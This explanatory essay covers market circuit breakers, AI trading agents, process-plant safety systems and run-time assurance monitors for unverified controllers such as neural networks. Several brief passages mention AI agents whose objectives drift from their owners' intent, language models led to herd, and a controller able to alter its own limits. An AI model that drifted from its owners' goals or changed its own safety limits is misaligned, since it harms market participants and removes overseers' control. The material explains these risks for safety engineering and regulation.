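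The best example in favour of trading halts is a five-second pause during the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell and recovered within minutes. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in its main stock-index future, and when trading resumed the price steadied and then began to rise. The US circuit breaker also halted the stock market on four days in March 2020. The index closed below the level of the halt on three of those days, but it never reached the second threshold, at 13 per cent. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market. The exchanges were assessing their own mechanism, and nobody can know what would have happened without the halts, but prices did not fall to the second threshold as they had in China.

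The flash crash also exposed a problem with firms' individual automatic stops. While the futures contract recovered, some shares traded for as little as a cent. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell had automatic systems that paused when prices moved too sharply. Each pause was sensible for the firm, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers.

### AI agents that react alike

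Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in *Agents of change* (2026), a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June, that AI agents could make a market fall much worse if many of them responded to the same event in the same way. The danger would be greater if their objectives had drifted from those their owners intended. Trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, she said, but that could change quickly.

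When agents trade alike, their combined orders can vary much more than if they acted independently. Suppose 100 agents each place net orders that typically vary by $1 million either side of zero. If they act independently, most of their orders cancel out, and the total typically varies by $10 million (√100 × $1 million). If the correlation between any two agents' orders is ρ, the total typically varies by √(100 × (1 + 99ρ)) million dollars. At a correlation of 0.5, this is about $71 million, even though each agent trades no more than before.

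A limit on each firm therefore does little to limit total sales. With a cap of $50 million each, the 100 agents can still sell $5 billion between them. Kill switches at individual firms might not help either, because no firm would see a fault. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee recognised in November that agents could strain markets even while each was working as intended.

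Breeden suggested studying several remedies. Firms might build public policy goals into their agents' objectives, or regulators might need a new guardrail, similar to a circuit breaker, to restrict or halt trading across the whole market when malfunctioning AI causes prices to collapse. She did not propose a threshold for triggering the guardrail or say who would operate it.

The US circuit breaker already stops trading after a large fall, whether people or AI agents caused it. A guardrail for AI would add little unless it acted earlier or stopped fewer traders. If it looked for faulty models, it would miss many working models all selling at once. If it stopped only AI agents, it would also remove any that were buying, as the firms' own pauses did in 2010. Agents that could predict the halt might also sell ahead of it faster than Chinese investors did.

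Breeden doubted that firms could instead rely on a human to approve every action by an agent. Members of an industry group that advises the Bank of England had already said in February that human oversight could come under strain as firms move agents from back-office work into markets, according to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

For now, few firms have gone that far. Business Quarter reports an October survey by the Bank and the FCA in which 46 per cent of the financial firms that completed the full questionnaire had agents that could act within defined restrictions, but only 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered financial services generally, so it is weak evidence about trading. Professional traders interviewed for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expected to keep their jobs for a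 while, partly because of the risk of rogue agents.

The Bank of England is trying to find out how AI agents would behave before they become common. In April, Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that its tests would focus on herding that could worsen a sell-off. The main experiment is *Project Logos* (2026), which the Bank is running with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. Language models act as portfolio managers in a simulated market, and researchers compare their decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to know what makes the models' decisions more alike, and how the models respond to constraints over time. BIS listed the project as ongoing in June, and Business Quarter still described it as work in progress in late November.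 Neither gave any results.

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of human investors. The models made more rational decisions than people and relied mainly on their own information instead of following the crowd, but they could still be led to herd when they were told to maximise profit and herding was the profitable choice.

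This is encouraging about herding in which investors copy each other. Breeden's concern also covers agents that never look at what the others are doing. If a hundred firms feed the same news to the same model, their agents can all sell at the same moment even though each relies entirely on its own information.

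## Safety instrumented systems and the meaning of independence

Process plants rely on several layers of protection, and their engineers estimate the risk of an accident by multiplying the chances that each layer fails. This estimate is right only if the layers fail independently. Layers that share a sensor, a power supply or a maintenance crew can all fail at once, as can a hundred trading agents that run on the same model. The industry has therefore had to work out what independence means for real equipment.

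### Why a plant has two systems

A plant's ordinary control system continuously holds temperatures, pressures and flows near their set points. Engineers often change this system, for example to make a different product or use less fuel. A safety instrumented system (SIS) normally does nothing until a measurement crosses a set limit, when it triggers an automatic response called a trip.

*Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance from an industry group called the 61508 Association, gives five reasons for keeping the safety instrumented system (SIS) separate from the ordinary controls. Separation makes a fault in the controls less likely to disable the SIS, and it lets engineers change the controls without touching the SIS. It also makes the SIS easier to validate, easier to protect from intruders and quicker to analyse.

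The main standard for these systems is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61511, which applies a broader standard, IEC 61508, to process plants. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009) reproduces the 2003 first edition of the central part of IEC 61511. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016) replaced that edition and, with a 2017 amendment, is still current. IEC (2026) included the amended version in the set of standards it put on sale in February. A new edition of IEC 61508 should appear in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

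### One trip from sensor to valve

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2008), the guidelines to the first edition, describes a typical trip in which a valve must close within five seconds of the pressure in a vessel reaching 100 bar. The valve might, for example, be on the feed line of a vessel whose outlet has just blocked.

A transmitter on the vessel turns the pressure into an electric current. If it covers 0 to 160 bar, it might send 4 milliamps at zero pressure and 20 at the top of its range, so 100 bar gives 14 milliamps. Because even zero pressure produces a current, the system can distinguish an empty vessel from a cut wire.

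The current goes to the logic solver, a small computer or a set of relays that compares it with the trip setting. At 14 milliamps, the logic solver cuts the power to a solenoid, a small electric valve that controls the air supply to the shut-off valve. Air pressure holds the shut-off valve open against a spring, so when the solenoid lets the air out, the spring closes the valve. As with the water tank's valve, a power cut would also close it, and so would a burst air hose.

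The five seconds must cover the whole sequence, from detecting the high pressure to shutting the valve. If the pressure is rising by 2 bar a second, it can reach 110 bar before the valve shuts, so the vessel must be able to withstand that. Under the first edition's default rules, the valve then stays shut until somebody resets the system, even if the pressure falls. Operators must also have a manual stop, such as a push button, that closes the valve without going through the logic solver.

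A trip can be expensive. Ed Marszal, who heads the safety consultancy Kenexis and sits on the US committee for these standards, gives the example of a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes can melt and burst, so the SIS cuts off the fuel. Restarting means clearing the furnace of gas and relighting it, which takes long enough to spoil the product. The tubes can usually last at least several minutes without flow, so some companies delay the trip and let the ordinary control system turn the fuel down to a small flame first. If the flow comes back in time, the plant avoids a shutdown.

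### Integrity levels and proof tests

A shut-off valve that has stuck open looks just like a working one, because the plant wants it open anyway. Engineers therefore rate a trip by its average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it will not work when the plant needs it. IEC 61511 sorts trips into four safety integrity levels:

| Level | Average PFD | Factor by which the trip cuts risk |
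|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Level 4 is rare in process plants. Under the first edition, designers should avoid it where they reasonably can and consider a safer process or additional layers of protection instead, because level 4 performance is hard to achieve and maintain over a plant's life.

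To find hidden failures, plants carry out proof tests, which check that the trip still works. Suppose a trip has λ undetected dangerous failures a year, and the plant tests it every T years and repairs whatever it finds. At a time t after a test, the chance that the trip has failed is about λt. This rises steadily from zero to λT, so the average is

PFD = λT/2.

If a trip has 0.01 failures a year and is tested yearly, its average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005. The trip therefore fails on one in 200 demands, which is within the range for safety integrity level 2.

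The formula assumes each test covers every part of the trip. Suppose the sensor contributes 0.003 failures per year, the logic 0.001 and the valve 0.006. Closing the valve stops production, so the plant tests the sensor and logic every year but the valve only at a major shutdown every five years. The PFD is then 0.004 × 1/2 + 0.006 × 5/2 = 0.017, and the trip drops to level 1. IEC 61511 allows different test intervals for different parts, but the calculation must use them.

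The failure rate is an assumption. At 0.01 failures a year, a single trip would fail once in a century on average, so its test records cannot confirm the figure for decades. A plant with 50 similar trips should find a failure about every two years at that rate. If it finds three a year, the assumed rate is probably too low. The guidelines recommend checking the assumed failure rate against plant records in this way, and doing the same for how often the plant needs each trip.

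A trip also needs more than a low PFD to meet a level. The figure comes mainly from random hardware faults, and according to the first edition, engineers can judge many design and procedural errors only qualitatively. That edition therefore normally required level 2 trips to have a spare sensor and valve, unless experience with the devices justified an exception. The second edition changed the requirements for spare hardware.

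### How much a second channel helps

Suppose the plant adds a second channel, with its own sensor, logic and valve, and either channel can stop the feed alone. The trip now fails only if both channels have failed. If they fail independently, the chance of this at time t is (λt)², and the average between tests is

PFD = (λT)²/3,

or about 0.00003. This is slightly worse than 0.005 × 0.005, which is 0.000025, because the plant tests both channels on the same day and both are most likely to have failed just before the next test. Testing them six months apart would bring the PFD down to about 0.00002.

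The channels may also share a cause of failure, such as a batch of faulty parts or a technician who sets both sensors wrongly. Engineers write β for the share of failures that affect every channel, and the formula becomes

PFD = ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2.

At a β of 10 per cent, the second term alone is 0.0005, and it soon outweighs everything else:

| Channels | PFD if all failures are independent | PFD if 10% of failures share a cause |
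|---|---|---|
| One | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Two | 0.00003 | 0.0005 |
| Three | 0.0000003 | 0.0005 |

If the channels fail independently, adding a second one makes the trip 150 times more reliable. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, the second channel makes the trip only about ten times more reliable, and a third adds almost nothing. The plant would gain more by reducing that fraction, β, for example by using a different type of sensor in each channel.

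The real β may be higher than designers expect. Creef's *Diversity and Independence with Regard to BPCS and SIS Systems* cites a study in which researchers at the Norwegian institute SINTEF reviewed maintenance reports from six facilities and found a larger share of common-cause failures than a standard handbook had estimated. The study covered only sensors and actuators, not logic solvers. If β were 20 per cent in the example, the PFD would be just over 0.001, and the two-channel trip would drop from level 3 to level 2.

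### Multiplying the layers

Return to the vessel with one SIS channel. Suppose its outlet blocks 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The ordinary control system usually notices the rising pressure and reduces the feed, but fails to do so one time in ten. The SIS fails one time in 200. The expected number of accidents is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00005 a year,

or one in 20,000 years. If the company accepts up to 0.0001 such accidents a year, the protection is good enough.

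But the SIS figure in this calculation must be the probability that the SIS fails when the control system has already failed. That equals its ordinary PFD only if the two failures are unrelated. IEC calls failures dependent when the probability of both occurring is greater than the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose 5 per cent of the control system's failures also disable the SIS. The SIS then fails in about 5.5 per cent of the cases where the control system fails, and the expected number of accidents rises to 0.00055 a year, 11 times the first estimate and well above what the company accepts.

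Dependence between the layers can be hard to see. Marszal points out that two transmitters with separate connections to the same pipe can still plug at the same time, because the same fluid fills both. That fluid may also plug a relief valve.

Multiplication also fails if one of the layers caused the problem. If the vessel's pressure rises because the control system wrongly opened the feed valve, the same control loop cannot count as protection. Without its factor of 0.1, the estimate for that event is ten times higher.

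The calculation fails in a different way if the plant needs the trip often. With a demand every week, it would give 52 × 0.005 = 0.26 accidents a year. But the SIS fails only 0.01 times a year, and each failure can cause at most one accident before someone repairs it, so the true figure cannot exceed 0.01. IEC 61511 rates such trips on a separate scale, based on dangerous failures per hour, where 0.01 failures a year reaches only level 1.

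### What IEC 61511 requires

The standard does not require complete separation. Under the first edition, an ordinary control system that does not meet IEC 61511 must be independent enough not to compromise the SIS, but the two may exchange data and even share a sensor or a valve. If a failure of the shared device could both create the danger and disable the trip, analysis must show that the overall risk is acceptable.

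Plant operators must also assess common-cause failures, both among the protective layers and between those layers and the ordinary controls. They must consider how independent the layers are, how much their designs differ, and how far apart the equipment is.

The standard then limits how much a plant may rely on its ordinary control system in the calculation. In the current edition, each protective function in that system may cut the estimated risk by a factor of at most ten, however well it has worked in the past. The first edition also bars a plant from assuming that the control system will fail dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

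Marszal explains how the current edition applies the cap when several functions run on the same controller. If a pump fails and the flow through the furnace stops, the company may count two protective functions: the automatic reduction to a small flame and an alarm that prompts an operator to act. If a fault in the control system stops the flow, the company may count only one. It probably cannot choose the automatic reduction, because that function normally uses the same flow sensor as the faulty control loop.

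The limit of two makes sense mathematically. Suppose each function independently fails one time in ten, and the processor they share fails one time in 500. The probability that two functions fail together is about 0.01 + 0.002 = 0.012, close to the 0.01 given by multiplying their individual probabilities. For three functions, it is about 0.001 + 0.002 = 0.003, three times the product. Marszal likewise found, using fault-tree analyses, that two functions sharing only a processor could cut risk a hundredfold, but three could not cut it a thousandfold.

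A hot backup, a second controller that stands by to replace the main one, does not count as independent. It takes over only when the system detects a fault in the main controller, and the two share firmware and some hardware. The Qantas A330 had a similar weakness because its second flight computer ran the same flawed algorithm as the first.

### The case for integrated systems

Plants once bought their control system and SIS from different suppliers and kept them entirely separate. Many newer designs connect them more closely:

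| Design | What the control system and SIS share |
|---|---|
| Air-gapped | No data connection |
| Interfaced | A simple data link |
| Integrated | A network, and sometimes the workstation that engineers use to program both |
| Common | The logic solver itself |

The 61508 Association argues that an integrated system can deal with common-cause failures more carefully than two unrelated products. With separate suppliers, a plant largely relies on different design teams making different mistakes. A single supplier can deliberately use different hardware and software in the two halves and have an outside body certify the result. The two logic solvers can still be in different places so that one fire does not destroy both. A common design can also detect more of its own faults. Creef adds that integration may reduce the costs of engineering and training.

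Creef nevertheless argues that plants have given up too much for these savings. He works for HIMA, which makes safety systems, so he has a commercial interest in the question. His main objection is to what he calls coupling factors, features that expose two systems to the same cause of failure. One example is a programming tool that serves both systems, because a bug or a typing error in it could affect both. A certificate shows that the SIS meets a given level by itself, but it does not cover how that SIS and a particular plant's controls might fail together.

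Creef reads the standard as calling for complete independence, which goes further than the standard's text. But the Association accepts much of his argument in its guidance. It warns that the same people may design and maintain both halves of an integrated system, and it recommends separate documents, test procedures and, preferably, teams. Following this advice reduces the savings from integration, but without it the staff can be a common cause of failure even if the hardware is separate and comes from different makers.

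### How Buncefield lost two layers

The gauge and the high-level switch on the Buncefield petrol tank measured the level in different ways, yet neither worked when the tank overflowed in December 2005.

The COMAH Competent Authority found that the gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and sometimes called in the contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, which never properly identified the cause. The defect log did not contain these faults, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened. According to IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, staff had given up logging them.

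The gauging system might have helped reveal the fault, because it could compare the movement an operator expected in a tank with the actual movement and raise an alarm if they differed. According to a paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, nobody appears to have set this function up correctly for the tank that night.

The switch had a different problem, which lay in the lever used to test it. As the tank filled, a floating lid was supposed to lift a weight, which would raise a magnet and set off the shutdown. To test the switch without filling the tank, a technician raised the lever, which did the same job as the lid, and then had to return it to horizontal. But the lever could also drop below horizontal, to a position useful only when the same model was installed to detect a low level. In a high-level switch, this position disabled the device, and with the padlock missing,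 nothing kept the lever out of it.

HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* warned other depots about the same danger. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from dropping too far. The pin is better than a padlock because nobody has to remember to use it.

The site had also become used to working without the switch. By early April 2004, staff knew that the previous switch on the tank was broken, but they kept using the tank for almost three months before a new switch arrived. Another busy petrol tank had no working switch for at least nine months. Maintenance tests showed that the new type of switch worked, but IChemE reports that operating staff said otherwise.

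The gauge and the switch were separate devices, but Motherwell maintained the gauge and had installed the switch, and the same managers failed to follow up faults in either. The gauge was unreliable and the switch was often disabled, so each weakness made the site depend more on the other device. Management never considered the two weaknesses together. An engineer who multiplied the devices' failure probabilities from a handbook would have got a reassuringly low figure that did not reflect conditions at the site.

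The Buncefield fire lasted five days, and about 2,000 people had to leave the area, according to IChemE. In its *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites*, the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, which ran the official inquiry, put most emphasis on keeping fuel inside the tank and concluded that this required high-integrity protection.

### Bypasses and missed tests

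A bypass is anything that prevents all or part of an SIS from acting. The IEC's examples include blocking a sensor's signal to the logic while the operator still sees the reading, holding the output in its normal state, using a programming tool to force an input to a chosen value, and running a pipe around the shut-off valve.

Plants need some bypasses. A furnace with a low-flow trip could never start if the trip were active before the liquid began to flow, and technicians may need to replace a sensor while the plant is running. But the trip cannot act during a bypass, so the fraction of time in bypass adds directly to the PFD. Starting from the level 2 trip with a PFD of 0.005, small lapses soon matter:

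| What happens | PFD | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The plant tests the trip every year | 0.005 | 2 |
| It tests the trip only every three years | 0.015 | 1 |
| It tests every year but bypasses the trip for four days a year | 0.016 | 1 |
| It tests every year, but one test in 50 leaves the trip disabled until the next | 0.025 | 1 |
| All three lapses occur | 0.046 | 1 |

With all three lapses, the trip fails about one time in 22 instead of one in 200. The vessel's estimated accident rate rises from 0.00005 to 0.00046 a year, although nobody has changed the design.

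More frequent tests can also make things worse. If each test requires a bypass of length d while the plant keeps running, the PFD is roughly

λT/2 + d/T.

The trip's average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is lowest when the test interval is T = √(2d/λ), where d is the time the trip is bypassed for each test and λ is its failure rate. For an eight-hour bypass and 0.01 failures a year, the best interval is about five months. Testing every month would keep the trip in bypass for 96 hours a year, which would raise the PFD to about 0.011 and put the trip in safety integrity level 1.

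A plant can reduce this added risk with compensating measures, which are planned and temporary. For instance, it might post someone beside the shut-off valve with a separate pressure gauge. When a plant keeps running with a faulty SIS, the first edition requires these measures to reduce risk at least as much as the working SIS would. But a person at a valve is unlikely to match a level 2 trip. If that person fails one time in ten, the vessel's protection is 20 times as likely to fail when needed during the bypass.

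The first edition requires designers to specify how each bypass will end, and it suggests an alarm to show when a trip is bypassed. Operators must also learn when they may use each bypass switch. A temporary bypass, like a temporary increase in a trading limit, can become permanent if nobody is responsible for removing it. Marszal warns against using one switch to bypass several devices, because a single mistake then disables them all.

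### Triton

These calculations treat failures as accidents, but in 2017 intruders reached the SIS at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes the malware they used, Triton, as a way to make safety systems stop working or work unsafely. The FBI holds a Russian research institute responsible, and US prosecutors have charged one of its employees.

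An attacker with this kind of access can choose when the SIS fails. A PFD of 0.005 describes how often the system happens to be broken when something else goes wrong. If someone disables the SIS and then causes the dangerous event, the probability that the SIS fails is close to 1, regardless of the plant's test records. A controller that could alter its own limits would undermine the calculation in the same way.

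The second edition of IEC 61511 added a requirement to assess security risks. The 61508 Association notes that these risks grow as the control system and SIS become more closely integrated, because an intruder who gets into one has a shorter route to the other. A mechanical relief valve opens when the pressure overcomes a spring, so it has no software for an intruder to change, although the fluid in the vessel can still plug it.

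## Run-time assurance: limits for controllers that cannot be verified

A safety instrumented system can usually deal with danger by shutting a valve, because most plants have a safe state within reach. A car at speed or an aircraft in flight still needs something to steer or brake it after the limit has acted. Run-time assurance provides this. A trusted monitor watches the system while it operates and overrides the unverified controller when danger is close, usually by handing control to a simpler controller that engineers have checked. The method suits neural networks because engineers can seldom prove in advance what one will do.

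### The Simplex design

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It lets a system use complex software, which often performs better, as long as simple software, which is easier to get right, can always take over in time. A neural network may drive a car more smoothly than a basic braking program, but only the braking program has to be correct for the car to stop.

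ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), a technical standard also known as F3269, applies this design to drones. It divides the system into five parts:

| Part | What it does | Needs formal assurance? |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Controls the drone in normal operation | No |
| Input manager | Checks data for consistency before the trusted parts use them | Yes |
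| Safety monitor | Detects when the drone is heading outside its set bounds | Yes |
| Switch | Passes on commands from either the complex function or the recovery function | Yes |
| Recovery function | Keeps the drone in a safe state | Yes |

A complex function is anything that has not gone through the usual aviation design checks, such as a neural network or an off-the-shelf part with no development records. A person can also serve as the complex function or as the recovery function, which is the standard's name for a fallback controller.

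If the drone crosses one of its bounds, ASTM counts this as a failure of the whole run-time assurance system, even if the complex function gave the bad command. The system protects only against dangers that the monitor can detect and a recovery function can handle. If a drone can detect a failed motor but has no recovery function that can fly without that motor, the system does not protect it against motor failure.

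The designer also has to decide when the main controller gets control back. If this happens as soon as the system is safe again, a faulty controller may drive the system straight back to the limit, and control can pass rapidly back and forth. The designer can instead require a set condition to be met first, such as a person's approval. The 2017 edition of F3269 suggested treating repeated takeovers during one mission as a possible sign that the main controller was not working properly.

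### Safe sets and a braking car

The monitor has to act while the fallback controller can still prevent harm. Engineers use the term "safe set" for the states from which the fallback can keep the system within its limits from then on. The safe set depends on the fallback as well as the limits, so a car with better brakes has a larger safe set.

Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 metres a second. The brakes take effect 0.5 seconds after the monitor intervenes and then slow the car by 5 metres per second every second. If v is the speed, t the delay and a the braking rate, the car needs a distance of

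d = vt + v²/2a = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres.

At 20 metres a second, the car is in the safe set if the wall is at least 50 metres away. At 49 metres, the fallback can no longer stop it in time.

Suppose the road is wet and the actual braking rate is only 4 metres per second squared. The car now needs 10 + 50 = 60 metres to stop. If the monitor still assumes a rate of 5, it intervenes at 50 metres, and the car hits the wall at about 9 metres a second, or 32 kilometres an hour. The software has worked as designed, but its guarantee holds only if the car can brake at the assumed rate.

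The 50-metre figure also assumes that the car holds its speed during the half-second delay, but an unverified controller might be accelerating. At 3 metres per second squared, the car would cover 10.4 metres during the delay and reach 21.5 metres a second, so it would need almost 57 metres in all. The monitor has to use this larger distance to guarantee safety whatever the controller does. Engineers also have to ensure that the car cannot accelerate any harder, which they can do with an authority limit on the throttle.

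Engineers can calculate the safe set for a car approaching a wall with one line of arithmetic, but they may be unable to calculate it in advance for an aircraft, whose state includes many speeds and angles. Hobbs and colleagues describe a method that needs only a small "backup set" of states already known to be safe, such as a car at rest off the road or an aircraft circling at a safe height. The monitor simulates the fallback from the current state. If the simulation reaches the backup set without breaking a limit, the current state is safe. But the further ahead the monitor has to simulate, the more its forecast can differ from what the aircraft would do.

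### Why the main controller can be a black box

At each check, the monitor calculates whether the system will be in the safe set at the next check even if the main controller gives the worst command it can. If so, the main controller stays in charge. If not, the fallback takes over immediately, while the system is still in the safe set and harm is avoidable. In both cases the system is in the safe set at the next check, and the same reasoning applies.

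As with the clamp on the water tank's valve, the limit holds however the main controller chooses its commands. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can therefore change the main controller without repeating the safety proof, which is useful when the controller is a neural network that developers often retrain.

NASA researchers have checked this reasoning with a theorem prover, a program that verifies every logical step of a proof. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues left the main controller undefined and proved that the whole system is safe if three conditions hold. First, the system must start in a safe state, with either the monitor's test passed or the fallback ready to take over. Second, the system must stay safe while the main controller is in charge, and whenever the monitor's test fails, the fallback must be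 able to take over from that state. Third, once the fallback has taken over, it must keep the system safe for as long as it runs.

They applied this to a drone following another drone. The monitor takes a sample at least every τ seconds, and the follower can close the gap between samples. Let V be the largest possible difference in speed between the drones and A the follower's braking rate. In the worst case, the follower closes Vτ metres before the monitor triggers braking and another V²/(2A) metres while braking. For a speed difference of 10 metres per second, braking at 5 metres per second squared and one sample per second, this comes to 10 + 10 = 20 metres, on top of the minimum spacing.

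During the proof, the researchers found that they also had to limit the time between samples to V/A, which is two seconds in this example. Without the proof, a programmer might have chosen the sampling rate for convenience, not realising that the safety argument depended on it.

However, the formula printed in the paper for the switching distance appears to be wrong. With the same figures it gives 7.5 metres, but the follower can close 10 metres before the next sample. The version in the theorem prover may well be correct. The proof covers only that version, though, so a drone programmed with the printed formula would not have the guarantee.

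In another of their examples, the fallback moves a drone sideways out of the path of an oncoming one. Suppose the drones must stay 50 metres apart, each flies at up to 20 metres a second, and the fallback can accelerate sideways at 4 metres per second squared. Moving 50 metres sideways takes 5 seconds. If the monitor samples every half-second, the drones can close 220 metres before the manoeuvre ends, so the fallback has to take over when they are still 270 metres apart. Once the drones have passed each other, the main controller can safely take back control.

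These proofs still place some restriction on the main controller. Slagel and colleagues assume a maximum speed, which something outside the controller has to enforce. They also set aside the practical difficulties of installing such a system on a real aircraft.

### Safety filters

A Simplex switch replaces the main controller's command completely, which can be abrupt. If the only fallback is full braking, passengers feel every intervention. A safety filter instead changes an unsafe command as little as possible.

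Many filters use a control barrier function, written h. It measures how far the system is inside the safe set and falls to zero at the edge. For the car, ignoring the delay, h can be the distance to the wall minus the braking distance:

h = d − v²/2a.

If the main controller requests an acceleration u_des, the filter chooses the acceleration u that minimises

(u − u_des)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh.

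The constant γ sets how quickly the car may use up its spare distance. h may shrink quickly when it is large, but must shrink more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it may not shrink at all. For h to qualify as a control barrier function, the car must always have some command available that meets this condition.

For the car, the condition works out as u ≤ a(γh/v − 1). The following table shows what happens at 20 metres a second if the controller keeps requesting an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, with a = 5 and γ = 0.5:

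| Distance to wall | Spare distance (h) | Highest acceleration allowed | Filter's command | Simplex command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | +2.5 | +1 | +1 |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 | −2.5 | +1 |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The filter makes the smallest change that its condition allows at each moment, but it starts to intervene much earlier than the switch does. A larger γ would make it intervene later and more sharply.

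A filter can also enforce several limits at once, with one condition for each. According to Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, a switch generally handles only one or a few limits and tends to be more cautious. However, a filter needs access to low-level commands such as thrust. If an AI system only chooses waypoints and another company's software does the steering, engineers may have to use a switch or adjust the target instead.

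Limits can also conflict. A car may need to brake for an obstacle while a lorry is close behind, so no command keeps a safe distance from both. Castrejon (2023), in *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*, reports that Kerianne Hobbs, who led both of these reviews, considered combining different safety systems one of the field's biggest challenges.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

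The most convincing evidence for run-time assurance comes from fighter jets, where the unverified controller is the pilot. Pilots can lose consciousness in a tight turn, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate so hard on a target that they fly into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into terrain.

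The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on US Air Force F-16s in late 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes how the system combines the aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain. The computer continually predicts the path the jet would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g. When that path would meet the terrain, with a buffer added, the computer flies the manoeuvre and stops as soon as the jet is clear.

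Ignoring the time needed to roll, a jet that pulls out of a dive at constant speed loses a height of

(V²/g) × ln[(n − cos θ)/(n − 1)],

where V is its speed, θ the dive angle, n the pull in g and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 400 knots in a 45-degree dive, a 5 g pull takes about 1,000 feet. If the jet could manage only 4 g, it would need about 1,300 feet, and a system that assumed 5 g would act too late. As with the car on a wet road, the safe set depends on what the fallback can really do.

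The F-16 system uses this one manoeuvre instead of working out the best escape each time. Engineers can verify a fixed manoeuvre in advance, and it takes little computing power. Pilots also recognise it from their training, and Hobbs and colleagues say this helped pilots trust the system.

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9 g. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the jet level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

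### Why Auto GCAS must not intervene too often

Auto GCAS was designed first to do no harm, second not to interfere with the pilot, and only third to prevent collisions. A sudden 5 g pull during aerial refuelling could itself cause an accident, so the system stays inactive then. It also gives the pilot no protection during landings, at very low speeds or when a subsystem it relies on has failed.

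False alarms can also lead pilots to switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single needless fly-up would probably be enough. To find out what counts as needless, engineers ran a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they felt they had to. From the results, the engineers decided that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before the last possible moment to recover. In the 45-degree dive above, the jet falls about 700 feet in that time.

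Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, which intervenes less but gives less protection. They can interrupt a manoeuvre too, so Auto GCAS is a soft limit for a conscious pilot. A soft limit is enough because the system's main purpose is to catch mistakes and blackouts, not to restrain a pilot determined to fly low.

The latest available counts are several years old. The Air Force said in 2022 that the system had saved 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots saved in the 12 F-16s. An F-22 has one seat, so the total would be 15 aircraft and 16 pilots. Castrejon's 2023 count of 12 aircraft and 13 lives matches the F-16 figures alone.

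Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, considers only one of the three F-22 events a definite save, while the Air Force Safety Center counts all three. Such cases are hard to settle because nobody can know whether the pilot would have pulled up in time. There is much less doubt when the pilot was unconscious, as in Arizona.

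The US Navy is adding similar protection to its F/A-18s. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) describes tests of a version for the older Hornets. One squadron made 16 flights over desert and mountains just to check for false activations.

### Certifying a neural network behind a monitor

Some failures on a commercial aircraft must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Testing cannot show that a neural network meets this standard. To be 95 per cent confident, engineers would need about three billion test hours without a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night more than 340 years. Mathematical proofs about neural networks are possible, but Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues note that they work only for systems with few variables and over short periods, which makes them impractical for complex spacecraft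 control.

Hobbs and colleagues, in a review from the Air Force Research Laboratory, see run-time assurance as a near-term way to certify controllers that cannot be verified. Engineers verify the parts that can override the network instead of the network itself. One approach requires them to check the monitor, the switching logic and the fallback controller thoroughly.

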